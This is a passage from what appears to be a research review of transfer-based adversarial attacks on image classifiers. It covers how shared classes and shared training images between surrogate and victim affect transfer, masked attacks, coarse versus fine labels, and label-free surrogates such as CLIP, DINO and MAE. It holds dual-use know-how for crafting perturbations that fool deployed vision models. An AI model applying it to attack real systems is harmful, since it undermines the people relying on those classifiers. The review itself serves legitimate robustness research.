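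The experiments varied how many classes the surrogate and victim shared, and how many training images they shared within those classes. Both models had the same architecture. Each combination was run five times with randomly chosen classes, and the outcome measured was the victim's drop in accuracy on test images from the shared classes.

The table gives the correlation between the average accuracy drop and each kind of overlap. A correlation of 1 would mean that the drop rose in a straight line as overlap increased, and −1 that it fell in a straight line.

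| Dataset | Classes per model | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 5 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 50 | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | −0.31 | 0.81 |

With five classes per model, attacks did better when the models shared more classes. With 50 classes per model, class overlap made little difference, and on CIFAR-100 attacks tended to do worse as overlap increased. Squared correlations on the two larger datasets show that a linear fit on shared classes accounts for 5 to 9% of the variation in attack success, while one on shared images accounts for about two thirds.

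The researchers have no explanation for the negative trend on CIFAR-100, but the amount of training data may have contributed. They meant to train every model on half the original dataset, but 50 classes of CIFAR-100 contain only 25,000 training images. Two models that share all 50 classes but no images can therefore have at most 12,500 each, while two models with no classes in common can have 25,000 each. Unless every model was trained on 12,500 images, sharing more classes sometimes meant training on less data, which would also exaggerate the benefit of shared images.

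The attack was also unusually strong. It ran for 1,000 steps with a budget of 0.3, nearly five times the usual 16/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Class overlap might affect weaker attacks differently.

Shared images probably matter, as other work also suggests. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) reports that attacks generally fail to transfer when the surrogate's training conditions, including data source and class balance, differ from the victim's.

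### Erratic results when few classes are shared

On both larger datasets, results varied more across the five repetitions as the models shared fewer classes. In a more detailed test on part of ImageNet, results varied widely when the models shared 25 classes or fewer. An attacker with only one attempt can't rely on the average result, because individual results are often far from it.

Some of this variation comes from the experiment's design. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so a test with two shared classes covers 200 images, compared with 5,000 when the models share all 50. The results also depend on which two classes are drawn. A tulip is probably easier to attack when the victim's other classes include roses and poppies than when they are mostly vehicles and furniture.

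Most studies of class count use only one draw of classes. Jalwana and colleagues used a single list of 25 classes, and their class count changed together with the overlap between surrogate and victim classes. The results on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet can't be used to correct for this reliably, because the direction of the overlap effect differs between the two datasets.

Low overlap was also a problem for adversarial training, a standard defense. When Richards and colleagues adversarially trained both the surrogate and the victim, the Mini-ImageNet victims were up to 5.9 points less accurate under attack than normally trained victims attacked using normally trained surrogates. The gap was smallest when the models shared all their classes. The researchers suggest that adversarial training prepares a model only for attacks built around its own classes. But training the surrogates this way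 may also have made their adversarial examples stronger, which may explain the lower accuracy instead.

### Hiding classes from the attack

Richards and colleagues suspected that ordinary attacks rely too much on similar classes that are easy to reach, such as another breed of dog. In the earlier example of a beagle, three quarters of the attack's upward push went to "poodle" and the rest to "tabby cat". If the victim has no "poodle" label, most of that push may be wasted.

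The masked attack hides a random subset of the surrogate's classes by setting their scores to zero before it computes the gradient. When the mask hides "poodle", raising that score no longer helps, so the attack raises only the score for "tabby cat". At every step, the attack applies 100 random masks and averages the resulting changes to the image. The perturbation then depends less on any single neighboring class and more on changes that help whichever classes are unmasked.

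On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, masking almost eliminated the effect of class overlap on average success. Attacks still transferred slightly less when the models shared fewer classes, as expected, and success rose fairly steadily with the number of shared images. It is less clear how much masking reduced the differences between repeated runs. The researchers say these differences stayed low when the models shared all their classes, but they were already low in that case before masking. A check on the full ImageNet showed the same general pattern, though with only one run per setting.

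The claimed benefit of the masked attack is predictability, not greater strength. An attacker or defender could run it once with few shared classes and no shared images, and treat the result as a lower limit. This is reasonable if the real victim resembles a model trained on a random half of the same dataset, but the limit is much less reliable if the victim was trained on different photographs or has broader labels.

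Results from the masked attack suggest that a fine-grained surrogate can transfer poorly even when its features are good. Such a surrogate has many similar classes, so an ordinary attack on it depends heavily on whether the victim has those classes too. Masking reduces this dependence without retraining the surrogate. The coarse loss described earlier goes further because it pushes "poodle" down along with "beagle", while masking only ignores "poodle" some of the time. An attacker with a fine surrogate can therefore choose how coarse to make the attack, but an attacker with a coarse surrogate can't recover distinctions that the network never learned. Richards and colleagues didn't test victims with merged labels, so it is unknown whether masking would help a fine surrogate against a coarse victim.

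Targeted attacks similarly depend on the classes used in training. Gonçalves and colleagues aimed two earlier generators, trained on 200 ImageNet classes, only at the other 800. About 30% of the errors were still in the 200 training classes, compared with about 20% for random noise. Their own generator, which matches features instead of class labels, produced such errors at close to the rate for noise.

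## The same data labelled coarsely and finely

Training every surrogate on the same inputs and changing only the labels would remove many of the confounds in the experiments so far. Several research groups have trained networks this way, but nearly all of them measured the networks' accuracy or resistance to direct attacks, not whether their adversarial examples transferred. No published experiment appears to have trained surrogates on one set of inputs at several label granularities and then tested their adversarial examples on a fine-grained victim. The existing work does show what networks learn from coarse labels, and what a surrogate learns limits what an attack on it can exploit.

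### Why merged labels can make a network fragile

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved that merging classes can make a network much easier to fool. Their data consist of $k$ clusters of points in $d$ dimensions. Each cluster represents a subclass, and its center represents the feature that distinguishes it. The centers all lie $\sqrt{d}$ from the origin, at right angles to one another. Some clusters make up a positive class and the rest a negative class of similar size. They trained a two-layer network on these points by gradient descent, starting from very small weights.

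If the network learns only the two merged labels, every neuron for the positive class points toward the average of the positive centers. The researchers call this feature averaging. The network classifies almost all clean points correctly, but a perturbation of length about $\sqrt{d/k}$ fools it on almost all of them. If the network learns the $k$ cluster labels instead, each neuron points toward a single center. Adding up this network's probabilities within each class turns it into a two-class classifier. Fooling that classifier takes a perturbation of length about $\sqrt{d}$, which is roughly $\sqrt{k}$ times as long as the one that fools the coarsely trained network.

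The averaged network is fragile because it adds up evidence from all the clusters in a class. An attacker can push a point slightly against every positive feature and toward every negative one, and the network sums these small pushes into a large change. When each neuron responds to only one feature, the network doesn't add the pushes together in this way.

Fine labels don't guarantee a robust network. Li and colleagues also constructed a network that fits the cluster labels almost perfectly and is still fragile. The benefit depends on gradient descent finding a more robust one, and they proved that it does for these data.

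### What the theorem implies for transfer

The theorem doesn't cover transfer, but the setting is simple enough that we can calculate it. The researchers' synthetic data have 3,072 dimensions and ten clusters, five in each class. The table shows how long a perturbation must be to fool the network it was made on, and how long it must be to fool the other network. The calculation starts from a cluster's center and ignores the random scatter within clusters.

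| Perturbation | Length that fools its own network | Length that fools the other network |
|---|---|---|
| Made on the two-class network | 17.5 | 87.6 |
| Made on the ten-class network, toward a cluster in the other class | 39.2 | 39.2 |
| Made on the ten-class network, toward a cluster in the same class | 39.2 | Never |

A perturbation made on the coarse network has to be five times as long to fool the fine network as to fool the coarse one. When the perturbation is just long enough to fool the coarse network, the fine network still gives the correct cluster nine times the score of any other. The nesting argument fails here, even though the clusters nest perfectly inside the two classes, because the two models stop agreeing once the attack begins to work. An attack made on the fine network transfers immediately if it crosses between the two classes.

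The two networks' gradients differ for the same reason. If the fine network considers all the wrong clusters equally likely and the two classes are the same size, the cosine between the two loss gradients at a cluster's center is

$$S = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k-1}}$$

This is one third for ten clusters and about a tenth for 100. The more subclasses an attacker merges, the less the surrogate's gradient resembles the victim's.

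The calculation is unfavorable to coarse surrogates partly because its clusters share no features. Real beagles and poodles share many, and the case for coarse labels depends on a surrogate learning them. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) models data in which an ordinary picture of a dog contains one feature common to all dogs and another specific to its breed. It proves that a network trained on the coarse labels learns only the common feature well, while a network trained on breeds learns both.

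An attack on the coarse network would then target a feature that the fine network also uses, which should help it transfer. But the attack would leave the breed feature intact, and the fine network could still use that to recognize the dog. If the fine network gives both features equal weight, the attack has to change the shared feature about twice as much to fool the fine network as to fool the coarse one. Shared features therefore make transfer easier than in the first model, but don't guarantee it.

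### Tests on digits, objects and superclasses

Li and colleagues looked for feature averaging in CIFAR-10 by merging the first five classes into one label and the last five into another. They took a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10, replaced its last layer with a small two-layer network, and trained only that network. With two labels, the weights for each label aligned about equally with all five of its classes, whereas with ten labels, the weights for each class aligned mainly with that class. However, the earlier layers had presumably learned from the ten original labels, so this test shows how the final layers combine fine features that the earlier layers already provide.

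For the main robustness test, they trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch. They used the same two groups for CIFAR-10 and divided the MNIST handwritten digits into odd and even. To get a two-class answer from a ten-class network, they added the raw scores of the five classes in one group and subtracted those of the five in the other. On both datasets, the ten-class networks stayed more accurate than the networks trained on two labels under direct attacks of increasing size.

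Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, had reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They imagined two classes of points, each grouped into small discs along one of two neighboring diagonals of a grid. A straight line separates the classes but passes close to the discs, while a boundary that bends around them leaves more room. Ordinary training tends to find the straight line because it is enough to separate the two labels. If every disc has its own label, the network also has to separate discs within each class, and the boundary between the classes bends more.

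Their plots of trained networks' decision boundaries fit this argument. The boundary was farther from the points when the network had a label for every disc than when it had two labels, though adversarial training moved it farther still. They then trained two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-100, one with the 100 fine labels and one with the 20 superclasses. They summed the fine network's scores within each superclass to get superclass scores, then attacked both networks directly. The fine-trained network made fewer superclass errors at every perturbation budget they tested.

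The CIFAR-100 result is probably more relevant to attackers, because its superclasses resemble the broad categories a person might choose, whereas the two CIFAR-10 groups put cats with airplanes and dogs with trucks. In both experiments, adding raw scores can make the differences between outputs very large, which flattens the loss and can weaken a gradient attack. Some of the fine-trained networks' advantage could come from this.

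### When fewer labels make a network more robust

Qian and colleagues found the opposite in adversarially trained networks. They trained ResNet-18 networks on the same CIFAR-10 images with different labels. The coarsest network might distinguish only dogs from everything else, the next might also separate out cats, and so on up to all ten classes. They always tested whether the network could tell if an image showed a dog. An attack succeeded only if it made the network misclassify a dog or label another object as a dog, so mistaking a cat for a truck didn't count against the finer networks.

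On average over 20 random orderings of the classes, robustness fell as the number of labels rose. Networks with six labels were little more robust than those with ten, but networks with four or two were clearly more robust. This gives some support to Jalwana and colleagues' claim about binary victims. In their experiment, adding classes also added images, whereas this one used the same images throughout.

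The difference in training may explain why these results conflict with the previous two. Ordinary training can produce a decision boundary close to the data, and fine labels make some of these boundaries less likely. Adversarial training already moves the boundary away from the data, so fine labels may mainly add more boundaries that the network has to keep away from the data. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation by training networks both ways on the same set of labels and measuring robustness in the same way. Qian and colleagues did find that, under ordinary training, extra labels slightly improved accuracy on clean images.

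Which classes an experimenter merges can matter even when the number of labels stays the same. Qian and colleagues also built classifiers that first choose between two groups and then choose a class within the group. Attacks on the first network succeeded much less often when it separated animals from objects than when it separated the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, although both versions used two labels and the same images.

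### What coarse training leaves out

Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2026), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, split the fine loss into two parts. If $p_i$ is the probability of the correct fine class and $p_c$ the total probability of its coarse class, then

$$-\log p_i = -\log p_c + \log\frac{p_c}{p_i}$$

The first part is the coarse loss, and the second measures confusion among siblings. In the earlier example, where the model gave "beagle" a probability of 0.60 and "poodle" 0.30, the fine loss is 0.51, of which 0.11 is the coarse loss and 0.41 comes from the confusion with poodles (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). The loss of a network trained on "dog" and "cat" doesn't include the second part, so the network has no need to learn to tell breeds apart. This effect arises when the surrogate is trained, whereas the coarse-gradient formula described what an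 attack ignores when its own loss is coarse.

Learning to separate fine classes within the same coarse class can also improve accuracy on the coarse classes. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, trained pairs of networks that differed only in their labels and the size of the last layer. The table shows how accurately each network assigned coarse labels to clean test images.

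| Images | Coarse labels | Fine labels | Accuracy, coarse training | Accuracy, fine training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10 | 98.42% | 99.20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20 | 100 | 85.04% | 85.05% |
| CIFAR-100, animals only | 10 | 50 | 81.42% | 83.44% |
| ImageNet dogs and cats | 2 | 10 | 92.68% | 94.67% |
| ImageNet fruit and vegetables | 2 | 17 | 89.65% | 93.15% |

Fine labels made practically no difference to accuracy on the full CIFAR-100, but Sanyal and colleagues found that they made a network more robust on the same 20 superclasses. Although the two groups used different networks, their results suggest that labels can change how easily an attack succeeds without changing clean accuracy. Clean accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether a coarse surrogate has learned the same things as a fine one.

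Fine labels don't always improve accuracy either. Pirovano and colleagues merged eight classes into two on several image datasets and trained much smaller networks, usually with one hidden layer. Fine labels helped when there were few training images, but as the datasets grew, training directly on the coarse labels caught up and then did better. The networks trained on fine labels also began making more mistakes on their training images, which suggests that they were too small for the harder task. Larger networks benefited more from fine labels, although the trend reversed for AlexNet, the largest model they tested, when it had very many parameters per image.

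The benefit of fine labels also depended on how the classes were grouped. With CIFAR-10 images of cats, dogs, cars and trucks, fine labels helped small networks when each coarse class mixed an animal with a vehicle, but not when the task was to tell animals from vehicles. The boundary between cats and dogs is part of the coarse boundary in the mixed grouping, but it is irrelevant to separating animals from vehicles.

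Cluster labels group similar inputs, so they usually resemble the first grouping. Fine labels can still help an attacker in that case, because the boundary between cats and dogs matters if the victim has to distinguish them.

### How far labels can be merged

Networks trained on coarse labels still learn some useful features. Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, trained networks on ImageNet after merging its 1,000 classes into 232, 85, 37, 17 or 5. They then trained each network further to identify 182 animal species in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, and tested it on photographs from cameras in other places. They measured how much more accurate each network was on the new cameras than expected from its accuracy on the familiar ones.

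The full 1,000 classes gave the best results, but merging them into 232 did little harm. Going down to 85 or 37 classes made no further difference. Going down to 17 caused another noticeable loss, yet even networks that began with five classes did much better than networks with no ImageNet training. The number of images mattered more than the labels. With 60,000 images in total, robustness was the same with four times as many classes as with four times as many images per class.

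These results concern natural changes such as a new background or camera angle, and a network that copes well with those can still fail under a tiny adversarial perturbation. The second stage of training also used fine labels for 182 species, so every network could learn distinctions that were missing from the merged ImageNet labels, whereas a coarse surrogate doesn't get this second stage. The experiment makes it plausible that moderate merging preserves many features, but it doesn't establish a safe minimum number of classes for an attacker.

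Hong and colleagues found that coarse labels did more harm when the final task was to distinguish ImageNet's usual 1,000 classes. They first trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection with about ten times as many images, using labels from several levels of its hierarchy. The finest labels produced the most accurate final model. When they merged the labels into roughly 1,000 classes, the extra images gave hardly any improvement over training on the smaller collection alone. The two studies measured different things, so their results don't conflict. But merging may well do more harm when the final task needs many fine distinctions, as it does for a victim with 1,000 classes.

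Finer labels help only up to a point. *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024) considers the extreme case where every image has its own label. A network could then tell the classes apart by details irrelevant to the final task. Hong and colleagues found that fine labels helped only if they formed a meaningful hierarchy and fit the final task. Cluster labels could meet neither condition if the clusters follow lighting or background.

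### Does a fragile surrogate transfer worse?

Under ordinary training, a coarse surrogate may be easier to fool than a fine one. This could reduce transfer if the attack stops as soon as the surrogate's label changes, because the perturbation would be smaller. In the synthetic example, such an attack would stop at a perturbation length of 17.5, less than half of what even a direct attack on the fine network needs. If the attack always uses its full budget, as image attacks often do, transfer depends less on the surrogate's fragility and more on the direction of the perturbation.

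Zhang and colleagues, in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, gave surrogates increasing amounts of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 and a small part of ImageNet. Transfer improved at first, then declined as the training became stronger. They attribute this to two opposing effects. Adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother, so its gradient changes less as the attack moves the image, which helps transfer. But it also makes the surrogate's gradients less similar to the victim's, which hurts transfer. The gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity only when the training is mild.

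Coarse labels may not involve the same trade-off. If merging labels makes a surrogate both more fragile and less similar to the victim, both changes could reduce transfer. But the simple boundaries that Sanyal and colleagues describe could make a coarse surrogate's gradients steadier, which would help transfer. Neither they nor Li and colleagues measured smoothness the way Zhang and colleagues did.

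Label smoothing hurt transfer even though it made the surrogates smoother on both datasets. Zhang and colleagues also found that the data changes that gave surrogates the best clean accuracy gave the worst transfer. An attacker therefore can't assume that a more accurate or smoother surrogate will produce adversarial examples that transfer better.

The prediction changes again if the attacker trains the surrogate adversarially. Qian and colleagues found that coarse labels make an adversarially trained network more robust, and Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that this added robustness could improve or reduce transfer, depending on how robust the surrogate already is.

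### The closest transfer test

One experiment measured transfer between networks trained on the same images with different labels, but mainly in the opposite direction, from fine labels to coarse ones. Sun and colleagues suggested in 2019 that combining models for simple tasks might keep a classifier robust. Qian and colleagues built such a classifier, called ROBIN, from ten CIFAR-10 networks that each separate one class from the rest. ROBIN chooses the class whose network gives the highest score. The surrogate was an ordinary ten-class network. All the networks were adversarially trained ResNet-18s.

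The table shows ROBIN's accuracy. The attacks in the first row limit the change to each pixel value, and those in the second limit the overall length of the perturbation. The targeted attack aimed at the class that ROBIN ranked second on the clean image.

| Perturbation budget | Clean images | Direct attack | Untargeted transfer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per pixel value | 80.5% | 44.8% | 63.5% | 72.6% |
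| 0.5 overall | 86.9% | 63.6% | 77.6% | 81.8% |

The untargeted transfer attack caused 48% of the direct attack's accuracy drop in the first row and 40% in the second. Qian and colleagues call this ineffective and suggest that a shared training set and task may not be enough for good transfer. But they didn't test the transferred examples on a second ten-class network, which might have resisted them just as well. In that case, the binary labels would have made no difference. ROBIN also combines ten networks, while the surrogate is a single network, and both choose their final answer from the same ten labels.

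ROBIN's gradients are better evidence that labels matter. For each image, the researchers compared the gradient of the correct class's network with those of the other nine and recorded the highest cosine similarity. It averaged about 0.2, much lower than the corresponding figure for five independently trained ten-class networks. All ten of ROBIN's networks had the same design and drew on the same images, so the difference probably comes largely from their labels. However, this comparison is between coarse networks with different labels, such as "dog or not" and "truck or not", and doesn't show how closely either one's gradient would match that of a fine-grained victim.

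## Surrogates trained without class labels

A surrogate can learn from images without any class labels, even ones produced by clustering. For example, it can learn to restore scrambled pictures or match photographs to captions. If adversarial examples made on such a surrogate transfer well, an attacker doesn't need fine labels.

### Surrogates built from twenty images

*Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020) provides the most direct comparison. Li and colleagues assumed an attacker who can collect only a few images. They trained each surrogate on 20 ImageNet images from two classes, including the image under attack. The surrogates were autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it.

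A plain autoencoder reproduces its input. In the rotation task, it receives a turned image and has to output the upright one, and in the jigsaw task it has to reassemble four shuffled tiles. None of these tasks uses class labels, but the prototype task does. For that task, the researchers picked one image from each class as its prototype and trained the autoencoder to output the prototype for every image in the class. The losses for rotation and prototypes are

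$$L_{rot} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \|D(E(T(x_i))) - x_i\|^2, \qquad L_{proto} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} \|D(E(x_i)) - x^{(y_i)}\|^2$$

where $E$ compresses the image, $D$ (the decoder) rebuilds it, $T$ turns it, and $x^{(y_i)}$ is the prototype for class $y_i$.

The victims were eight ImageNet models with 1,000 labels that averaged 87.6% accuracy on the clean images. The table shows their average accuracy under attack at perturbation budgets of about 25/255 and 20/255, for pixel values from 0 to 1.

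| Surrogate | Training images | Labels | Victim accuracy, budget 0.1 | Victim accuracy, budget 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 20 | None | 57.8% | 65.1% |
| Jigsaw | 20 | None | 46.0% | 54.4% |
| Rotation | 20 | None | 45.4% | 53.4% |
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 2 | 81.3% | 81.6% |
| Prototype, one decoder | 20 | 2 | 33.9% | 45.7% |
| Prototype, 20 decoders | 20 | 2 | 31.3% | 43.1% |
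| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 1,000 | 36.3% | 39.2% |

Labels made the autoencoders better surrogates. The prototype task with one decoder lowered the victims' accuracy by 11.4 points more than rotation did at the larger budget, and by 7.7 points more at the smaller one. But labels weren't essential, since the rotation surrogates lowered accuracy by 42 points without any. Labels also weren't enough by themselves. The ordinary classifiers were trained on the same kind of two-label, 20-image sets as the prototype surrogates but lowered accuracy by only 6 points, probably because they memorized their few images. Attacking the classifiers' middle layers worked only slightly better, leaving the victims' accuracy at 77.4%, compared with 28.8% for the prototype surrogates.

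The comparison between rotation and prototypes doesn't fully isolate the effect of labels, because the prototype task also changes what the network has to output. In addition, the rotation surrogates were trained without labels, but the researchers needed labels to attack them. The attack pushed a surrogate's output away from the original image and toward images from the other class, which the researchers used labels to choose.

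The ranking also depends on the perturbation budget. The best 20-image surrogates beat a ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet at a budget of 0.1 but lost to it at 0.08. Li and colleagues noticed that their altered images can contain visible moiré-like artifacts, so some of the success at 0.1 may come simply from image damage. The ResNet-50 was also at a disadvantage because its attack apparently lacked the extra middle-layer step they used on the autoencoders.

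### Better training without labels

Two years later, better training removed most of the advantage of using labels. Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations*, also started with 20 images per surrogate. Before each update, they perturbed the images slightly to spoil the reconstruction, then trained the autoencoder to restore both the perturbed and the clean versions. This is a mild form of adversarial training that needs no labels. Their attack also needed no labels, because it worked by making the reconstruction worse.

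They tested seven of the eight earlier victims at a budget of 0.1. With the 2020 training, the best label-free surrogate reduced the victims' accuracy to 43.3% and the prototype surrogate reduced it to 29.3%, a gap of 14 points. With the new training, the figures were 24.8% and 22.8%, a gap of two points. Against four vision transformers, the gap shrank from 10 points to four. Much of the benefit of labels in 2020 apparently came from compensating for weak training.

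Training on more images also helped. Malik and colleagues trained one autoencoder on 79,000 unlabelled paintings with the rotation task, and its adversarial examples lowered the accuracy of the same seven victims to 17.8%. None of the 20-image surrogates trained with labels lowered it as far, even though paintings look different from ImageNet photographs. However, these tests used the same large budget and had no control with random patterns.

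### One transformer design, with and without labels

A 2025 attack called dSVA allows a comparison on full-sized training sets. Wu and colleagues used three vision transformers with the same design, all trained on ImageNet. One was trained on the usual class labels, DINO was trained to give similar outputs for different views of the same picture, and MAE was trained to fill in hidden patches. dSVA trains a generator to alter pictures so that features near the end of the surrogate differ as much as possible from those of the clean picture. The perturbation budget was 10/255, and the main victims were 12 ImageNet models.

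When the researchers ran dSVA on each transformer, both unlabelled surrogates produced stronger attacks than the labelled one against all 12 victims. They conclude that training surrogates on labels hinders attacks on transformer features. But in their own results, the labelled transformer can be a strong surrogate under a different attack. The table gives averages over the 12 victims. CDA is an older generator attack that, unlike the one from *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, works on the surrogate's class outputs.

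| Surrogate | Attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled transformer | *Beyond ImageNet Attack* | 26.1% |
| Labelled transformer | CDA | 75.6% |
| DINO | dSVA | 65.1% |
| MAE | dSVA | 66.4% |
| DINO and MAE together | dSVA | 79.5% |

With CDA, the transformer trained with labels beat each of the two trained without them. Only those two used together did better, and adding a second surrogate often helps whether or not it was trained with labels. The researchers chose which layer to attack by testing DINO and MAE, so that layer may not have suited the labelled network. Surrogates trained without labels can evidently compete with labelled ones trained on the same images, but these results don't show that removing labels improves transfer.

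Wu and colleagues also attacked the coarse and fine tasks from *Beyond ImageNet Attack*. Using DINO and MAE together, dSVA averaged 69.8% on birds, cars and aircraft but only 21.4% on the four coarse tasks. The older generator, made with a DenseNet-169 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labels, averaged 68.0% and 22.9%. Since surrogates trained without labels produce almost the same gap, the surrogate's label set probably doesn't cause it. The victim models or their images are more likely causes.

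The results again depended on the victim's architecture. The older generator did better than dSVA against the ResNet-50 victims (90% versus 64%) but worse against the other two architectures (57% versus 73%).

### Captions instead of classes

CLIP learned from images and their captions instead of a fixed list of classes, and it classifies an image by comparing it with short texts. It has one encoder for images and another for text, and training gives an image and its caption similar vectors. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) used CLIP-style encoders as surrogates to make a single perturbation that an attacker can add to any image.

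The perturbation moves each image's embedding away from its original position, so the attack doesn't use class labels. The attack drew on pools of 16, 32 or 64 encoders and used a quarter of the pool at each step, favoring encoders that the perturbation wasn't yet fooling. The perturbation budget was 12/255.

The victims were nine other CLIP encoders, which classified images from eight datasets. The success rate here is the drop in accuracy divided by clean accuracy. The first two rows of the table show earlier attacks, and the second of these was designed for CLIP.

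| Surrogates | Average | CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | STL-10 (10) | Cars (196) | ImageNet (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three ImageNet classifiers | 50.8% | 79.3% | 25.9% | 28.5% | 30.9% |
| One CLIP encoder, earlier attack | 51.6% | 63.7% | 28.2% | 38.1% | 40.4% |
| One CLIP encoder | 48.4% | 72.7% | 19.2% | 26.3% | 31.2% |
| 16 CLIP encoders | 69.2% | 86.6% | 46.8% | 52.1% | 56.0% |
| 32 CLIP encoders | 73.6% | 86.9% | 50.4% | 60.0% | 62.8% |
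| 64 CLIP encoders | 75.6% | 87.6% | 57.1% | 64.6% | 63.4% |

A single CLIP encoder was no better a surrogate than three ImageNet classifiers together, even though the victims were also CLIP models. The earlier perturbations came from other groups' code, however, and may have had different budgets. The large improvement came from using many encoders. The number of classes in the test had no consistent effect: with 64 encoders, success rates on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which both have ten classes, differed by 30 points, and the rates for cars and ImageNet fell in between. The victim networks were the same for every dataset, so the images probably account for much of the difference.

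Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of surrogate encoders matters, unlike the choice of surrogate dataset. When they replaced ImageNet with MSCOCO, another photograph collection, the average success rate with 16 encoders fell from 69.2% to 65.4%. This 3.8-point drop is small compared with the 21-point gain from using 16 encoders instead of one, although on STL-10 the rate fell by 9.5 points.

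"Surrogate dataset" here means only the images used to compute the perturbation. The encoders had already learned from their own collections of captioned images, and the experiment doesn't show that those collections are unimportant. The 16-encoder pool includes encoders trained on the same datasets as two of the nine victims, the 32-encoder pool covers three, and the 64-encoder pool covers four. Some of the gain from adding encoders could therefore come from shared training data.

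The same perturbations also worked on four models that have no label set and describe images in free text. With 64 encoders, they lowered the quality of these models' captions for MSCOCO pictures by 29 to 64%. The models are built on CLIP-style image encoders, so they resemble the surrogates despite having a different type of output.

### When CLIP needs class labels

*MF-CLIP* (Zhang, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) found that an unmodified CLIP can be a poor surrogate. The targets were classifiers of pet breeds, flowers, cars, food, scenes, satellite images and human actions. Adversarial examples made with a ResNet-50 CLIP transferred to these targets less well than those made with an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same design.

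The proposed explanation is that CLIP, much like a surrogate trained on coarse labels, had learned broad distinctions well and narrow ones badly. In a plot of its features for pictures of 37 pet breeds, cats and dogs formed two distinct groups, but the breeds within each group lay close together.

MF-CLIP first trains CLIP further on the victim's own classes, with a loss that forces the classes apart by a set angle. It then trains a generator to alter pictures, within a limit of 16/255, so that the tuned model misclassifies them. The attack lowered the victims' accuracy by an average of 56 points, 15 more than the best competing attack for each victim.

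This supports the idea that class distinctions help, but tuning gave the attacker more than finer labels. It normally used the same pictures that the researchers then attacked, along with their correct labels. The amount of data also mattered. On 102 kinds of flowers, attacks lowered accuracy by an average of 55 points after tuning on the full set of pictures, and by 26 points after tuning on a tenth of it with the same number of classes.

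The generator probably contributed more than the tuning. Zhang and colleagues also gave the tuned CLIP to four competing attacks that normally used an ImageNet ResNet-50. Averaged over all datasets and victims, the accuracy drop they caused rose from 18 points to 24, compared with 56 for MF-CLIP. All the attacks in that comparison used a tuned CLIP, so the remaining 32 points must come from something else, most likely the generator, although the researchers take the result as proof that their tuning makes the attack strong. The six-point gain is a better estimate of what the tuned surrogate adds to an ordinary attack, though a generator may gain more from it.

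A direct test of label granularity would have been to tune CLIP twice on the same pet pictures, once with 37 breed labels and once with only "cat" and "dog".

### Rich features or very fine labels?

The success of surrogates trained without class labels has two plausible explanations. One is that transfer depends on whether the surrogate has learned a rich set of visual features, and labels are only one way to learn them. The other is that these surrogates are in effect trained with extremely fine-grained labels.

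CLIP's training loss gives the second explanation some support. For image $j$ in a batch of $N$ captioned pictures, half of the loss is based on

$$-\log \frac{\exp(\operatorname{sim}(z_j^x, z_j^t)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} \exp(\operatorname{sim}(z_j^x, z_k^t)/\tau)}$$

where $z_j^x$ is the image's vector, $z_k^t$ is the vector for caption $k$, and $\tau$ sets the scale. This has the same form as an ordinary classifier's loss, with each caption in the batch serving as a class that contains one picture. Methods that learn from different views of a picture often work in a similar way. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2020) describes an attack on such a model that needs no class labels, because it makes the model confuse one picture's identity with another's.

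Captions can be specific about one part of an image and vague about another. The caption "my dog at the beach" describes the setting, which the label "beagle" does not, but it leaves out the breed. This may be why CLIP, which is trained on captions, separated dogs from cats but not one breed from another. *DarkLLM* (2026) describes CLIP as a coarse-grained surrogate, in contrast to SAM, a model that outlines individual objects in an image.

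MAE is harder to explain as a case of very fine labels, because its task never requires it to tell one picture from another. It still transferred about as well as DINO to the ImageNet victims. On birds, cars and aircraft, the two tied at 51.8% in one version of dSVA, while DINO led by 57% to 40% in another. The rotation and jigsaw autoencoders don't have to identify individual pictures either. These results favor the rich-features explanation, although MF-CLIP suggests that features can be rich overall and still lack the distinctions a particular victim uses.

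Differences in scale make it hard to draw a firmer conclusion. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures, over 300 times as many as are in ImageNet's training set, so it differs from an ImageNet classifier in the amount of data as well as the labels. Wu and colleagues left out DINOv2, a newer version of DINO, for this reason. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) used DINOv2 to attack detectors of synthetic images. Perturbations made on DINOv2 succeeded 31% of the time against detectors built on CLIP and 28% against detectors built on Swin, another transformer. Perturbations made on CLIP or Swin succeeded against DINOv2 detectors only 8 to 10% of the time. All these detectors perform the same task, so the asymmetry must come from the underlying networks and how they were trained.

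Attackers who target models that handle both images and text mostly use CLIP as a surrogate. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) lists seven such attacks from 2025 and 2026, all of which use at least one CLIP encoder. One of them also uses DINOv2.
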